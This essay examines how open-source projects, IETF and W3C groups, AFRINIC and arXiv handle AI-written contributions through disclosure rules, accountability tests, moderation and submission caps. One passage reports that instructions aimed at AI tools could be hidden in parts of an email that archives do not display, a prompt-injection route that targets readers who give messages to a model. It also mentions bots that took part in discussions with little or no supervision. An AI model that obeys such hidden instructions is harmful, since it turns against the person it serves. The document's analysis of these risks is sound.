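Maintainers can try to encourage disclosure by making it safer or by making it riskier to hide AI use. The maintainers of Deno, a system for running JavaScript, promise no penalty for using AI but reject pull requests if they suspect undisclosed use. Rejecting on suspicion makes hiding riskier, but it also brings back the problem of false positives. Kornia's maintainers have contributors choose between "human-written", "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated", and promise not to punish anyone for misjudging the unclear boundary between the last two. By contrast, the maintainers of Mypy, a tool that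 checks Python code, close pull requests from newcomers if a model wrote most of the code with little human input, so a newcomer who discloses this gives them grounds to close the request.

Few reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey would reject a patch only because AI wrote it, but Yang and colleagues say researchers still need to study how often open-source contributors hide AI use and whether mandatory disclosure biases maintainers against those who comply. An experiment could test for this bias by showing reviewers the same patch with and without an AI label. Comparing acceptance rates alone would not isolate the bias, because labelled patches may differ in quality from the others.

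### What a label can change

An honest label helps a maintainer decide how closely to read a contribution. The maintainers of Spec Kit, a GitHub project, ask for disclosure because without it they find it hard "to determine how much scrutiny to apply". A maintainer with ten hours to review ten patches, four of them labelled, might spend an hour and a half on each of the four and 40 minutes on each of the others. That may well be a better use of the ten hours, but if five more patches arrive, labelling them won't give the maintainer more time to read them.

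The same limit applies outside software. A US agency that learns a chatbot drafted a comment would probably still have to answer any significant point in it.

A label reduces how much maintainers have to read only if they use it to turn work away. The disclosure rule then becomes a partial ban, which gives contributors the same incentive as a full ban to hide their use of AI. The maintainers of Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, are gentler. They mark pull requests that seem entirely machine-made as "maybe automated" and close them after three days unless a real person responds. The sender has to reply before the maintainers spend more time, though an agent could write that reply. An honest contributor marked by mistake only has to reply once.

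Disclosure rules also help maintainers assign blame. If Kroah-Hartman suspected that someone had left out the tag, he could ask, and "if they lie, well, that's on them". A lie would give him a reason to distrust that person's later work, even if the patch was good. But he would first have to discover the lie, and Vlastimil Babka pointed out in the discussion of Brauner's patch that people can deny using AI. He thought this had probably happened already in the kernel's memory-management code, but he could not prove it.

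Permanent tags also let people search old commits. If a model turned out to have copied licensed code, or to make a particular mistake repeatedly, maintainers could look for the patches it had helped to write. This works only if the tag names the model, so the kernel gave up much of this benefit when it shortened the tag to "LLM". LPAR objects that without any tags nobody can readily tell whether AI-generated code caused a defect. It also argues that companies could escape the kernel's open-source licence, because US copyright does not cover purely AI-generated material and nobody would know which parts people had written. The second claim seems overstated, since the kernel contains decades of code written before these tools existed. If most AI users left the tag out, the record was already too incomplete to settle either question.

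### Projects that ask for no disclosure

A few projects tell contributors that they need not disclose AI use. The maintainers of ClickHouse, a database, call AI a normal developer's tool, like an editor, an operating system or a keyboard. They welcome descriptions of contributors' methods but do not require them. Goose is itself an AI agent, and its maintainers would find it odd if a contributor had not used one. Cypress, a testing tool, neither restricts AI nor requires disclosure, and Python's maintainers appreciate disclosure but leave it optional.

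The kernel developer NeilBrown made the argument more carefully in a message quoted in *LLM disclosure* (Corbet, 2025). As he understood it, people need not credit a tool, however fancy, if they can defend the change as well as if they had written it themselves. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, made a similar point in October 2026, when he rejected rules against using AI for particular tasks. He joked that, by the logic of such rules, the project should forbid compilers and make developers write assembly code to prove they understood their programs.

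The comparison with a keyboard holds only under NeilBrown's condition, because a model, unlike a keyboard, often produces code that its user has never read. But according to Kicinski, people who fail this condition also leave out the label, so a project may lose little by dropping it. The label also becomes less useful as AI spreads, because if 95 patches in 100 carry it, a reviewer cannot use it to decide which ones need extra care.

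Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, still wanted clear expectations about AI, even if some contributors ignored them. Replying to Layton's proposal, Pinchart (2026) noted that under a separate kernel guideline, contributors should disclose their use of code-generating tools, and wanted the page on AI assistants to keep mentioning this. Corbet's experience gives this view some support, because maintainers can hardly remind people of an unwritten rule.

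### Answering for the work

Projects that drop disclosure rules usually hold contributors responsible for their code instead. At CloudNativePG, which runs databases on cloud systems, "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer's question. The maintainers can enforce this without knowing how a contributor wrote the code. For example, they ask why a patch locks a file twice and close the request if the contributor cannot explain it.

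This test takes some of the maintainer's time, and a contributor can pass the question to a chatbot. Stenberg describes asking people about the claims in their reports and receiving effusive apologies that seemed to come straight from a model, so that his team was talking to a bot through a human. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, which checks code for errors, similarly refuse to spend review time "babysitting someone's Claude instance".

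Partly for this reason, projects are often stricter about conversation than about code. In the survey by Hora and colleagues, 27.8 percent of policies forbade AI-written communication, nearly twice the share that forbade AI-written code. These bans are hard on people like Feng, who use AI to write in a second language. The maintainers of Directus, a tool for managing data, avoid some of this harm by letting people use AI to draft, refine or translate what they write. Participants in the IETF and W3C have argued about the same problem, as described in the next section.

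Maintainers can also ask for evidence they can test. Kicinski thought it "100 times more important" for contributors to explain in plain English how they found a bug, whether they had triggered it and how it affects users. The kernel's current instructions for AI-assisted bug reports follow this approach. For any nontrivial bug, the assistant must try to build a reproducer, a small program that makes the bug appear, and stop if the bug is not real. It must also write a fix and state plainly what it could not build or test. The assistant must never send anything itself, so a person reviews the result.

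Evidence submitted with a report helps only if someone tests it. In May 2025 curl received a report of a flaw in its handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol. It included a proof of concept and output from a debugging session, but the session was fake and named a function that did not exist in curl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said he wasted far too much time on it. A rule requiring senders to supply working evidence would have given him a clear reason to reject the report, but he would still have had to discover that the evidence was false.

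Responsibility rules also keep out some people with useful work. Yang and colleagues warn that a beginner may have a correct fix but be unable to explain how it affects the rest of a large program. The maintainers of Gemini Voyager tell contributors that they do not have to understand every line an agent writes, which means someone else must understand those lines, either during review or when they break.

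A signature is also of little use if nobody can reach the person behind it. Shambaugh, for example, could not have reached the anonymous operator of the matplotlib agent.

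## Norms and moderation in standards discussions

A maintainer who gets no sensible answer about a patch can close the pull request, but a standards group has no such easy remedy because its work is the discussion itself. In 2026, participants at the IETF, at W3C and on an African address registry's policy list argued about how people should use AI in that discussion and when a moderator should step in.

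### Why a standards list is exposed

Anyone can post to an IETF list, and the group has to address any substantive objection, whoever raises it. If a chair proposes a conclusion and nobody objects, the chair may take the silence as agreement. btw.media's *Mailing list consensus after the mailing list declines* accepts that silence can close a question people have reviewed well, but silence doesn't show that anyone read the document.

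Suppose a group is deciding whether to shorten a timeout in a protocol. Two participants post forty long AI-written messages about it in a week. The only engineer who knows that the shorter timeout would cut off satellite users gives up reading on the second day. The chair asks for objections, hears none and moves on. The flood of messages changed the result without anyone outvoting the engineer or winning the argument.

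### The IETF thread of February 2026

On 7 February 2026, Nick Hilliard complained to the IETF's general discussion list about "AI slop emails" in working groups. His message, which Moriarty quoted in her reply, described poorly thought-out contributions that looked pasted from a chatbot. When others pointed out mistakes, he wrote, the replies were peculiarly polite and either acknowledged the mistakes or denied there was a problem. He suspected that people were feeding a group's messages to a model and posting its answers.

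He did not object to AI as such, and said overcoming the language barrier was a good use of it. He was concerned that a model can produce a reply in seconds, while writing one by hand takes time and thought, and that the people who know the subject have to review both. He expected this to burn them out. Moriarty had a similar experience as a teacher. Assignments that students generate with AI and do not read usually take her much longer to review than ones they write themselves. She added that standards work is often too new for a model to have learned about it.

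Hilliard had also asked whether the IETF had guidelines, and John Levine (2026) thought it did not. He suspected that many people who send AI slop see nothing wrong with it, but said this does not excuse them, just as it does not excuse other disruptive behaviour.

The thread grew to more than 80 messages, many of them about disclosure. Michael Richardson wanted the IETF to decline all AI help because of the copyright risk. Brian Carpenter (2026) could not see how it would do that, and suggested asking people to disclose AI use instead. Draft authors would say yes or no when asked if they had used AI, and people sending email would add a line such as "AI contributed to this text". Readers could then decide whether it mattered, as they do with patent disclosures. Bob Hinden, whom Levine quoted in another reply, liked the idea for drafts but probably not for email.

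Christian Huitema asked what counted as AI-generated. One author may refine a prompt until the output is acceptable, another may write a draft and ask a model to improve it, and a third may accept or reject suggested endings to each sentence. Carpenter's yes-or-no question avoids defining the term, since all three would answer yes. But someone who pasted in a model's answer without reading it would also answer yes, and Hilliard's readers most need to recognise that case.

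By July the complaints had spread beyond email to the IETF's meeting in Vienna, where Mark Nottingham's *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation* described groups flooded with AI-generated drafts and bots that seemed to be taking part with little or no supervision. He argued that the IETF's authority comes from its participants' expertise, so its openness may have become a vulnerability. He also said AI could be "really good" for participation because it can translate messages, explain an issue or help busy people catch up.

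### Farrell's case and Feng's case

Stephen Farrell and Chong Feng, who had clashed over Feng's AI-assisted messages, published the first version of their draft on 30 July 2026 and revised it a week later. The draft covers email, slides, chat and comments on GitHub, but not the text of standards documents, which have their own rules on copyright and patents.

Farrell, writing as a reader, listed some signs that make him suspect AI, including flattering openings, an odd fondness for geometric words such as "seam", and long replies that arrive sooner than a person could have written them. He found the lack of uncertainty more disturbing. He wrote that people using AI seem not to ask others what they mean, perhaps because the tool picks a likely meaning and treats it as given.

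An engineer might write that a server should drop the connection, meaning only after an error. A colleague who was unsure would ask when, but a model might produce six paragraphs on the dangers of always dropping it. The group would then have to clear up a misunderstanding that a one-line question could have prevented.

Farrell would treat messages written with AI as spam because readers cannot see which tool a sender used or how carefully the sender checked the result. Confirming the sender's identity would not resolve his objection, which also applies to real people known to the IETF. But he concedes that ignoring these messages will not work if AI use becomes common or its signs disappear. He also accepts that translation could open the IETF to many capable engineers who find English difficult.

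Feng is one of those engineers, and uses AI only to express positions already formed. The argument for this is that someone can have a precise technical idea but struggle to express it in idiomatic English, which comes easily to native speakers but takes others effort in every message. With AI, Feng can avoid that effort and still take responsibility for the ideas.

APNIC's *The emerging role of AI in governance discussion* (2026) supports this use. APNIC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, notes that people discuss internet policy overwhelmingly in English, although many have to translate their ideas into it. Readers who refuse to engage with AI-assisted messages may miss ideas that would have helped them understand a proposal better.

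Feng habitually checks that each draft says what was meant, but the people who need the most help with English are also the least able to notice when a draft has changed their meaning. For example, an engineer might want to say that a change will break older routers, and the AI might write that it "may affect interoperability in certain deployments". The engineer may not notice that the warning has become vague, which a fluent reader would see at once. Writing a short, blunt message or asking for a translation back into the engineer's own language would make such changes easier to catch.

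Feng also argues that AI systems cannot originate ideas and can only recombine what they learned in training. That claim is doubtful for current systems, but the case for language help depends instead on Feng having decided what to say.

The two authors disagree about whether it would be better if AI-assisted messages showed no signs of AI use. Without those signs, readers could no longer dismiss a second-language writer because of style, but they would also lose their only warning that a sender might not have read the message.

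### The draft's advice and the replies

Farrell and Feng make four recommendations, which they call "extremely tentative":

- Form a position before using AI.
- Check that the AI's draft still expresses that position.
- Always be open about how AI helped.
- Ask other senders about their AI use, on the list if necessary, but without accusing them.

They are more certain that the IETF should develop guidelines, because without them people may lose confidence in email discussion.

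The revised draft records replies from the IETF list and a few that the authors received privately. One was that attempts to ban AI in discussion won't work. Another was that newcomers are the most likely to break any policy because they won't know about it. The point about newcomers seems right for a forum that anyone can join by sending an email. A chair would have to explain the rule to each new sender, so the rule should be short and the first reminder friendly.

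Someone else warned that declarations of AI use could become like cookie banners, so common that people stop noticing them. The comparison fits a fixed line such as Carpenter's, which would soon appear under most messages. It fits a description like Feng's less well, because "I wrote this in Chinese and checked the translation" gives readers something to judge. But few people will write that every time, and contributors often leave out even a simple tag, as described in the previous section.

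Several replies concerned personal voice. People who have argued on the same list for years learn to interpret each other. If one engineer writes "this might be a small problem" only before serious failures, regular readers will stop and look. AI redrafting could remove that clue, and a new version of the model could change how the same person sounds overnight. Redrafting also makes it harder to tell whether a poorly informed sender is willing to learn, which affects how much effort readers put into a reply.

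Feng hopes to solve part of this with Odyssey, a personal AI agent that records Feng's interests, reasoning and past positions so that its drafts sound more like Feng. If it works, readers will get a consistent voice, but that voice won't be evidence that Feng worked on a particular message, because Odyssey could produce it whether or not Feng did. Newcomers who draft with AI lose less, because readers don't yet know their voice, and they may gain a great deal from clear English. One reply noted that well-connected people with good English have always had an easier time at the IETF.

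Other participants suggested using AI to shorten messages, or publishing guidance that people could give to their AI agents. Nottingham had already written similar instructions for an assistant to be terse, avoid invented citations and leave sending the message to a person who can defend it. Such instructions could reduce clumsy messages from well-meaning people, but they won't affect anyone who chooses not to install them.

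Readers can use AI too. Nottingham's other tool collects IETF documents, emails and meeting records so that a model can answer questions about them, such as which objections a proposal is likely to meet. This could help a newcomer avoid repeating an old argument. But Farrell and Feng point out that someone could hide instructions to AI tools in a part of an email that the archive may not display. Like the ICML organisers' hidden phrases, these instructions would affect only people who gave the message to a model, but their purpose would be to attack those people.

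In late August APNIC reported that the discussion was continuing. APNIC's impression was that opinion had moved over 18 months to two years from a strong presumption against AI, to a belief that nobody could prevent its use, and then to suggestions that careful use might be beneficial overall. It still saw a clear divide. The August draft was still the two authors' own document, with no formal standing in the IETF. It expires on 7 February 2027 unless they renew it, and Farrell does not expect it to become a published standard or policy.

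### W3C's advice and a stricter group

In March, the Advisory Board of W3C, which develops standards for the web, published general advice titled *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work* (2026). It lets people choose whether to use AI, but each person remains responsible for the work. Hidde de Vries, a self-described AI sceptic, wrote it with the more optimistic Elena Lape, according to W3C's *Advisory Board publishes Position Statement on AI in Standards Work*. Neither W3C as a whole nor its members have endorsed it.

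The Advisory Board sees the most promise in tasks where an expert can inspect the result. A group could ask a model for ten examples of a proposed feature during a meeting, test the idea against them, then throw the examples away. Models can also check spelling, look for gaps in a specification and suggest names. They are less useful for defining something that doesn't exist yet, because they may not have information about the latest discussions.

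The board's main concern about discussion is "second-hand burdening", in which people use AI to generate long arguments and leave others to read them. It also warns against handing the minutes entirely to AI. W3C groups traditionally take notes by hand, which requires someone to interpret what the group understood. A model may attribute a remark to the wrong person or fill the record with irrelevant detail, and people who missed the meeting would then rely on that record.

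The W3C's Credentials Community Group wanted firmer rules. In a message quoted in Herman (2026), Mahmoud Alkhraishi, one of the group's chairs, said its existing block on bots would stay and invited views on three interim rulesets. All three would ban language models and agents from the mailing list, but they differed on whether people could use these tools to write specifications. The chairs reasoned that if a sender will not spend time writing a message, the community has no reason to spend time reading it.

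This reasoning fits someone who pastes a chatbot's answer, but not Feng, who may spend longer on an assisted message than a native speaker would on an ordinary one. Alkhraishi acknowledged that many members struggle with English and that AI helps them. Banning AI completely on the list would still take that help away when they have to argue with others.

Daniel Hardman, in the same exchange, proposed a test based on accountability. He considered it unethical that an agent had been taking part in its own name while the person running it stayed hidden. He saw a known participant's use of AI differently, because the group could hold that person responsible. Herman went further and wrote that he answers for anything he publishes under his name, whatever tools he used. He predicted that people would go elsewhere if W3C restricted AI.

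Accountability doesn't shorten the messages, however. On 17 April Marcus Engvall started a thread called "The Slopification of the CCG" (the group's initials). One participant argued that the real problem was verbosity as a strategy, not AI, and reported a small experiment in which about a quarter of the forum's members could not reliably recognise AI text. If so, a length limit would be easier to enforce than a ban on AI text. Another participant, Will Abramson, agreed with a colleague that the community still lacked the shared expectations it needed.

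### The dispute at AFRINIC

The same argument arose in July 2026 at AFRINIC, which hands out internet addresses in Africa. Its policy mailing list was debating a rule for naming AS-SETs, the lists of networks that operators use to filter routes. After someone asked for a pause in AI-generated posting, several participants began discussing who could write what, and how.

Mike Burns opposed swamping the list with long AI messages, which he compared to a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a computer with requests. Otherwise, he wanted people to treat an AI-written argument exactly as if the sender had written it, because dismissing it for its source would be ad hominem. Dhlamini (2026), in *RPD Digest, Vol 222, Issue 92*, defended AI drafting on similar grounds. Dhlamini argued that the list could act against spam, impersonation, automated flooding or excessive duplication, but that a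 ban on writing tools would let familiar participants turn their preferences into "an unwritten permission system". Taye Medoye also opposed swamping, but doubted that AI could meet the standard of originality expected of written work.

Burns and Dhlamini found that they agreed. Their rule is fairer to second-language writers than a ban, and moderators can apply it without detecting AI. But it doesn't define a flood. If ten people each send one 800-word message a day, none of them has swamped the list alone, yet everyone else has 8,000 words to read, which takes about 40 minutes at 200 words a minute.

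Rejecting an argument because a machine wrote it would be an ad hominem mistake. But a busy reader has to decide how much time to give a message before knowing whether its argument is any good. It is reasonable to base that decision partly on whether the sender usually understands what they post, provided that the chair still deals with any serious objection the reader skipped.

### What moderators can do

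The IETF was already discussing its moderation rules when Hilliard sent his complaint, and it published a new policy the same month. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which oversees the IETF's standards work, had approved the policy, according to the IETF's *Protocol Action* notice. The policy, set out in *IETF Community Moderation* (Eggert and Lear, 2026), does not mention AI.

Working-group chairs moderate their own lists and other online forums. A new team of at least five moderators, initially, writes common procedures and steps in when a chair does not respond or when someone disrupts several forums at once. Chairs and moderators may, for example:

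- warn someone privately or publicly;
- review messages before they reach the list;
- limit how often someone posts, a defence that the next section examines;
- suspend someone from one or more forums.

Moderators must immediately tell a person about any action that restricts their participation, and must announce suspensions of more than 14 days. Anyone who disagrees can go to the responsible area director, then appeal to the IESG and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. Moderators cannot use the policy to delete messages or keep people out of meetings.

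These powers take effect only when the IESG has approved the team's procedures. Until then the previous rules apply, which Eggert and Lear describe as slow, cumbersome and inconsistent between lists. In late August the IETF's page for its discussion-list moderators still named three people working under the older rules, which suggests the change had not yet happened, though the page may have been out of date. The older rules let those three restrict inappropriate posts that form "a pattern of abuse", which hardly describes long, polite and mistaken emails sent in good faith.

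The new policy would fit that person better, but not perfectly. It protects "engaged, respectful discussion" on the forum's subject, and disagreeing with the group does not in itself count as disruption. A sincere sender of AI-written messages could claim this protection. But the policy's examples of disruption include sealioning, or making endless requests for evidence while staying polite, so courtesy does not protect a sender from a complaint about wearing people out. Moderators may also act on behaviour that the examples leave out. They probably have enough power to deal with an exhausting sender, but there is no agreed threshold for using it.

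A sensible first step would be for the chair to ask the sender privately for one short message giving the objection, the reason for it and what would resolve it. Eggert and Lear criticise the old process for assuming that disruptive people are misguided and will change if someone reasons with them. That assumption may be correct for many AI users, if Levine is right that they think their messages are fine.

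If the messages continue, the chair could review them before they reach the group. If 60 people each spend three minutes reading a long email that adds nothing, the group loses three hours. A chair who reads it first and holds it back loses only three minutes, but has to do this for every message from that sender. The chair could also wrongly hold back a valid objection, and the group would never know that someone had raised it.

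Moderators should be careful about taking Farrell's comparison with spam literally. The policy lets them handle unsolicited bulk messages without the usual reports, which makes sense for advertising. If a chair handled a real participant's AI-assisted arguments the same way, that person might not learn that nobody was receiving them. An individual reader can ignore a message, but the chair must judge whether the group has answered the objections in it.

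The rules also have to protect people from false accusations. Nottingham asked whether it might be harassment or unprofessional conduct to announce that you are ignoring someone because you believe they are an autonomous AI or are using AI carelessly. Farrell and Feng's advice to ask without accusing is kinder, but even a polite question could become tiresome if second-language writers had to answer it every week. A chair could ask once, in private, and not raise it again.

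### Meetings and slow procedure as protection

One reply in Farrell and Feng's draft suggested that the IETF's meetings, in person or online, and its slow progress already serve as "self-defense" mechanisms. Both make it harder for someone to maintain a position they do not understand, though neither exists to control AI.

In a meeting, someone can ask a follow-up question and expect an answer within seconds. A person who has thought about the timeout proposal can say what happens to satellite users, or admit they don't know. Someone who has only forwarded a model's emails will probably struggle, though software that listens and suggests answers could help them get by. Meetings also limit length because people have to take turns speaking, whereas ten people can email ten essays overnight.

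This test also works against honest people. Feng can spend several rounds correcting a written message but cannot do that at a microphone. An engineer who writes fluently with AI but speaks halting English may seem to have let AI do the thinking. People who cannot afford the travel, get a visa or take a week off work cannot come, and online meetings still fall in the middle of the night for part of the world. Mailing lists were valuable partly because, as btw.media notes, they let engineers who could not travel take part. If groups started giving more weight to people they had met, they would lose some of that benefit.

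Groups could reduce the harm by sending questions in advance and accepting written answers from people who find live discussion in English difficult. Answers prepared with AI would show less about the sender's understanding, but answers to several connected questions would still be harder to fake than one essay.

A standards discussion that lasts two years gives readers time to see whether a participant remembers earlier objections, changes position for a reason and helps with dull work such as testing. The slow pace does little to save readers' time, because they have to read the messages before they can notice the pattern. It also favours anyone who can keep posting with little effort. A volunteer with a job and a family may drop out after a year of long threads, while a person with an AI agent can go on posting for as long as the group exists.

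Nottingham also raised the possibility of discounting drafts until a group has agreed on the use cases, the practical problems that a standard should solve. A finished-looking draft used to show that someone cared enough to write it, but a group could now receive five in a week for a problem that nobody has. Participants could leave these drafts unread until they agreed that the problem mattered. A newcomer with a good solution to an unfamiliar problem would have to wait longer and persuade people without the document that might have convinced them.

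## Limits on how much one person may submit

A rate limit caps how many contributions one person or account may send in a given period or keep open at once. IETF chairs can limit how often a disruptive person posts, and other forums now set limits for everyone. Moderators can apply a limit without reading a contribution or working out whether a machine wrote it. For the same reason, the limit restricts a scientist with three good papers as much as a careless sender.

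### arXiv's two papers a month

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers per calendar month. All subject categories share the allowance, so nobody can send two papers on AI and then two more on statistics. Since 2024 arXiv has also limited each submitter to three active submissions, meaning papers still going through its process. Revisions have a separate limit of one a week after the fifth version.

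Papers that moderators reject also count toward the limit, because someone still had to look at them (闻乐, 2026). If arXiv counted only accepted papers, a person whose work was always rejected could keep submitting without limit. Authors who delete a paper before arXiv announces it get the slot back, although a moderator may already have spent time on it. Each paper counts only against the person who submits it, not the co-authors. arXiv makes no exception for conference deadlines, so it advises authors to plan ahead.

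arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The second figure came with almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or more than one for every five papers. Cutts (2026), in *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*, puts the number of volunteer moderators at about 300, which works out at roughly 135 papers each that month.

404 Media reporter Gault (2026) writes that arXiv complained of thin papers, "salami papers" that slice one study into several, and dense AI-written text. arXiv still lets authors use AI if they disclose it and the research meets its standards. To show how quickly people can now produce a paper, 闻乐 cites Raphael Wimmer, a researcher who used an AI tool to write a paper in 54 seconds about an experiment that never took place.

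Boboris described the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out how many papers an author using AI can reasonably submit.

arXiv was growing long before this, but more slowly. Submissions took eight years to double from 9,869 in September 2016, which is growth of about 10 percent a year. They then doubled again in two years, or about 40 percent a year. The category for AI research grew more than sixfold in those two years, while other categories roughly doubled. A physics example appears in the blog post *Looks Like it is Happening…*, which counted 1,137 papers on high-energy theory between 1 January and 1 February 2026, up from 659 a year earlier.

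A rise in submissions is not always a sign of AI. In *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, the blogger paulgp compares growth rates instead of totals and finds that machine-learning papers grew by 18 percent a year in both 2022–2024 and 2024–2026.

### The arithmetic of a cap

Suppose each person i would send xᵢ papers in a month, and the cap is c. The forum then receives:

total = Σ min(xᵢ, c)

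The total is the sum of what each person would send, counting no more than the cap for any one person. The table applies this to an invented server with 1,000 submitters and a cap of two.

| Submitters | Papers each would send | No cap | Cap of 2 | Cap of 2, heaviest 20 evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| 80 | 3 | 240 | 160 | 160 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 40 | 400 |
| **Total** | | **1,540** | **1,100** | **1,460** |

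The cap cuts the total number of papers by 29 percent, and most of the reduction comes from 20 people, who are 2 percent of the submitters. They send 26 percent of the papers without the cap and less than 4 percent with it.

The last column shows what happens if they spread their papers over co-authors or extra accounts. Each needs nine other names, with two papers under every name, and the total climbs back to 1,460. The only papers the cap still keeps out are 80 from people who had three to send, and those people were hardly the problem. (Forums can make false accounts harder to open, as the section on identity checks explains.)

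A cap also does not limit the number of submitters. If 450 new people each sent this server one paper, the total under the cap would rise from 1,100 to 1,550, slightly more than the server received before the cap.

Some of the reduction is only a delay, since a person who finishes three papers in October can submit the third on 1 November. arXiv's rule allows two submissions a month, or 24 a year, so it permanently holds back only people who would average more than that. Because the limit resets each calendar month, someone could submit two papers on 31 October and a third the next morning, although the limit of three active submissions would hold back a fourth.

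### October's record

arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4 percent more than in September. It looks like a failure, but the relevant comparison is with the number that would have arrived in October without the cap, and nobody observed that number.

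The October total doesn't show whether the cap reduced submissions. Over the previous two years, submissions had grown by just under 3 percent a month on average. At that pace, October would have brought about 41,500 papers, and the cap would appear to have prevented none. If growth was speeding up and 45,000 papers were on the way, the cap kept out nearly 3,000. Monthly figures also vary with holidays and conference deadlines, and because arXiv capped every category on the same day, there is no uncapped category for comparison.

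A total also doesn't show who sent the papers. The heaviest submitters may have cut back sharply while thousands of new people sent their first paper. arXiv could find out by counting papers per submitter before and after 1 October, and by checking whether the same groups of authors now submit under more of their members' names. Data on how long papers wait for a decision would also help. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement about the cap that a small share of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. If those authors now send less, moderators could be better off even in a month with record submissions.

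### Counting every co-author

arXiv counts a paper only against the submitter's allowance, so a paper with five authors can go in under any of five allowances. The open-access blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns submitting. arXiv comes close to encouraging this by telling co-authors to coordinate who submits. This is a sensible way for an honest team to keep the cap from blocking real work, but a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can do the same.

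A stricter rule counts each paper against everyone named on it. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026), which took effect on 4 November, limits each person to three submissions, as author or co-author, in any twelve months. The period is rolling, so the count does not reset in January. If any co-author has already reached the limit, the journal will not consider the paper. Authors must declare that they are within the limit and may not open second profiles to avoid it.

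The journal's submissions had risen 19 percent in a year, and one scholar had sent six manuscripts in four months. Its editors argue that readers will lose almost nothing from the cap on submissions per person, because they know of nobody in recent years who published more than three articles there in twelve months.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because authors do not know in advance which of their papers the journal will accept. If each paper has a one-in-ten chance, someone who sends six can expect 0.6 acceptances on average and someone who sends three can expect 0.3, although both figures are far below three. The editors' better argument is that they hope authors will judge their own work more realistically and send the rest to journals that suit it better, since an author who can send only three papers has a reason to pick the best three.

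This rule is most likely to affect junior members of large research groups. Suppose a laboratory's director has already appeared on three submissions this year. A doctoral student who wrote a fourth paper with the director must wait, send it elsewhere or leave the director's name off, which would be dishonest if the director contributed. The editors doubt that even large labs produce more than three suitable papers a year, but each person may request permission for a fourth submission once a year.

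The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, introduced a similar rule for grant applications in September 2025. It accepts at most six a year from any principal investigator, meaning a scientist who leads or co-leads a project. NIH acted after one investigator submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. Expert panels take a long time to assess grant applications, so even a few people applying at that rate can use up many hours of review.

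### Conference limits

Conferences set much higher limits. The *2027 Author Guidelines* for CVPR, a large computer-vision conference, let each author put their name on up to 25 papers, the same as the year before. The organisers reject any beyond that without review. Few researchers would write 25 papers for one conference, so the limit mainly affects heads of large groups and people who submit papers in bulk.

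ACL Rolling Review organises peer review for conferences in computational linguistics. From October 2026, its *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) allows each author 20 papers per reviewing cycle, at most five of them as first or joint first author. The first author has usually done most of the work, so the limit of five restricts people who produce papers quickly, while the limit of 20 leaves room for professors who advise many students.

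Judging by the service's own figures, limits per author would not have solved its problem. In May 2026 it received about 17,000 papers, of which roughly 6,500 (38 percent) came from authors with no available publication record. These papers added no qualified reviewers. Most of their authors had sent only one, so a cap of one paper per person would still have left most of these papers in the queue.

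The organisers therefore also limit the total to what reviewers can handle. Each paper has to name a qualified person who will review or help run the process, and that person can support at most two papers, which means doing up to ten reviews. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for any spare reviewing capacity, and the organisers may reject papers that lose without reading them. Suppose every paper needs three reviews and each supporter does five per paper. Three supported papers would bring in 15 reviews and use nine, leaving six, enough for two papers from the lottery.

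This prevents arrivals from exceeding capacity, which a limit per author cannot guarantee. The loss falls mainly on newcomers. A first-time author who knows nobody qualified must rely on luck or persuade a qualified outsider to support the paper. Organisers considered giving new authors one free submission but rejected the idea because of the numbers involved. To soften the effect, they have widened the qualifications for reviewers and plan a mentoring scheme.

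CVPR is more lenient toward newcomers. Its new rule for 2027 lets each author submit one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. A newcomer can still submit a single paper, but the rule stops a team of newcomers from submitting ten. If thousands of newcomers each submit one, though, CVPR will face the same overload as ACL Rolling Review.

### Sent and still open

The curl project limits how many pull requests each contributor may have open at once. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg (2026) announced that this limit had been lowered to two. Pull requests made with AI had increased steeply over the previous month or so. Many were of poor quality, and some people pasted in long machine-written explanations, perhaps because they did not understand their own changes. The limit applies whether or not a contributor uses AI.

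Under this rule, the number of pull requests a person can send depends on how fast maintainers deal with them, so it falls automatically when maintainers are busy. If each takes a week, a contributor can send about two a week, or around 100 a year. That drops to 24 a year, as many as arXiv allows, if each takes a month.

The limit also caps the backlog. Sixty contributors can have at most 120 pull requests waiting. If curl instead let each person send two a month, those 60 people could add another 120 every month, even if the maintainers hadn't finished the last batch.

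The limit also gives contributors a reason to finish what they start. Someone who wants to send a third patch has to answer the reviewer's questions about the first two or withdraw one. Stenberg said this was the limit's purpose, because he preferred that people get each change right before sending more.

A limit on open items does little against bad work that maintainers reject quickly. If they close a useless pull request within ten minutes, its sender can immediately open another. A monthly cap that counts rejections, like arXiv's, would stop that person after two. The limit on open items also makes reliable contributors wait for reviewers. A programmer with five small, unrelated fixes may have to hold back three because nobody has had time to review the first two.

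arXiv uses both kinds of limit. If moderators put two of a submitter's October papers on hold until the middle of November, that person can send one more on 1 November but then has three active and must wait. The monthly cap would have allowed a second.

### Whose time sets the pace

Avasthi (2026), a biologist, objects that the size of the scientific record now depends on how much volunteers can handle. Avasthi argues that the people who work fastest with AI are often the ones the scientific community most wants working in the open. They may run an analysis overnight and have their next question by morning, but they still choose the questions and judge the results themselves. Avasthi thinks arXiv should change its process, which depends on a person looking at every paper, instead of asking scientists to slow down.

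The description fits ACL Rolling Review better than arXiv. ACL's organisers set the total by the number of available reviewers. arXiv limits each person but accepts any number of people, and it took in more papers in October than in any earlier month. Still, because moderators are short of time, arXiv's cap holds back even a prolific scientist whose papers are all sound.

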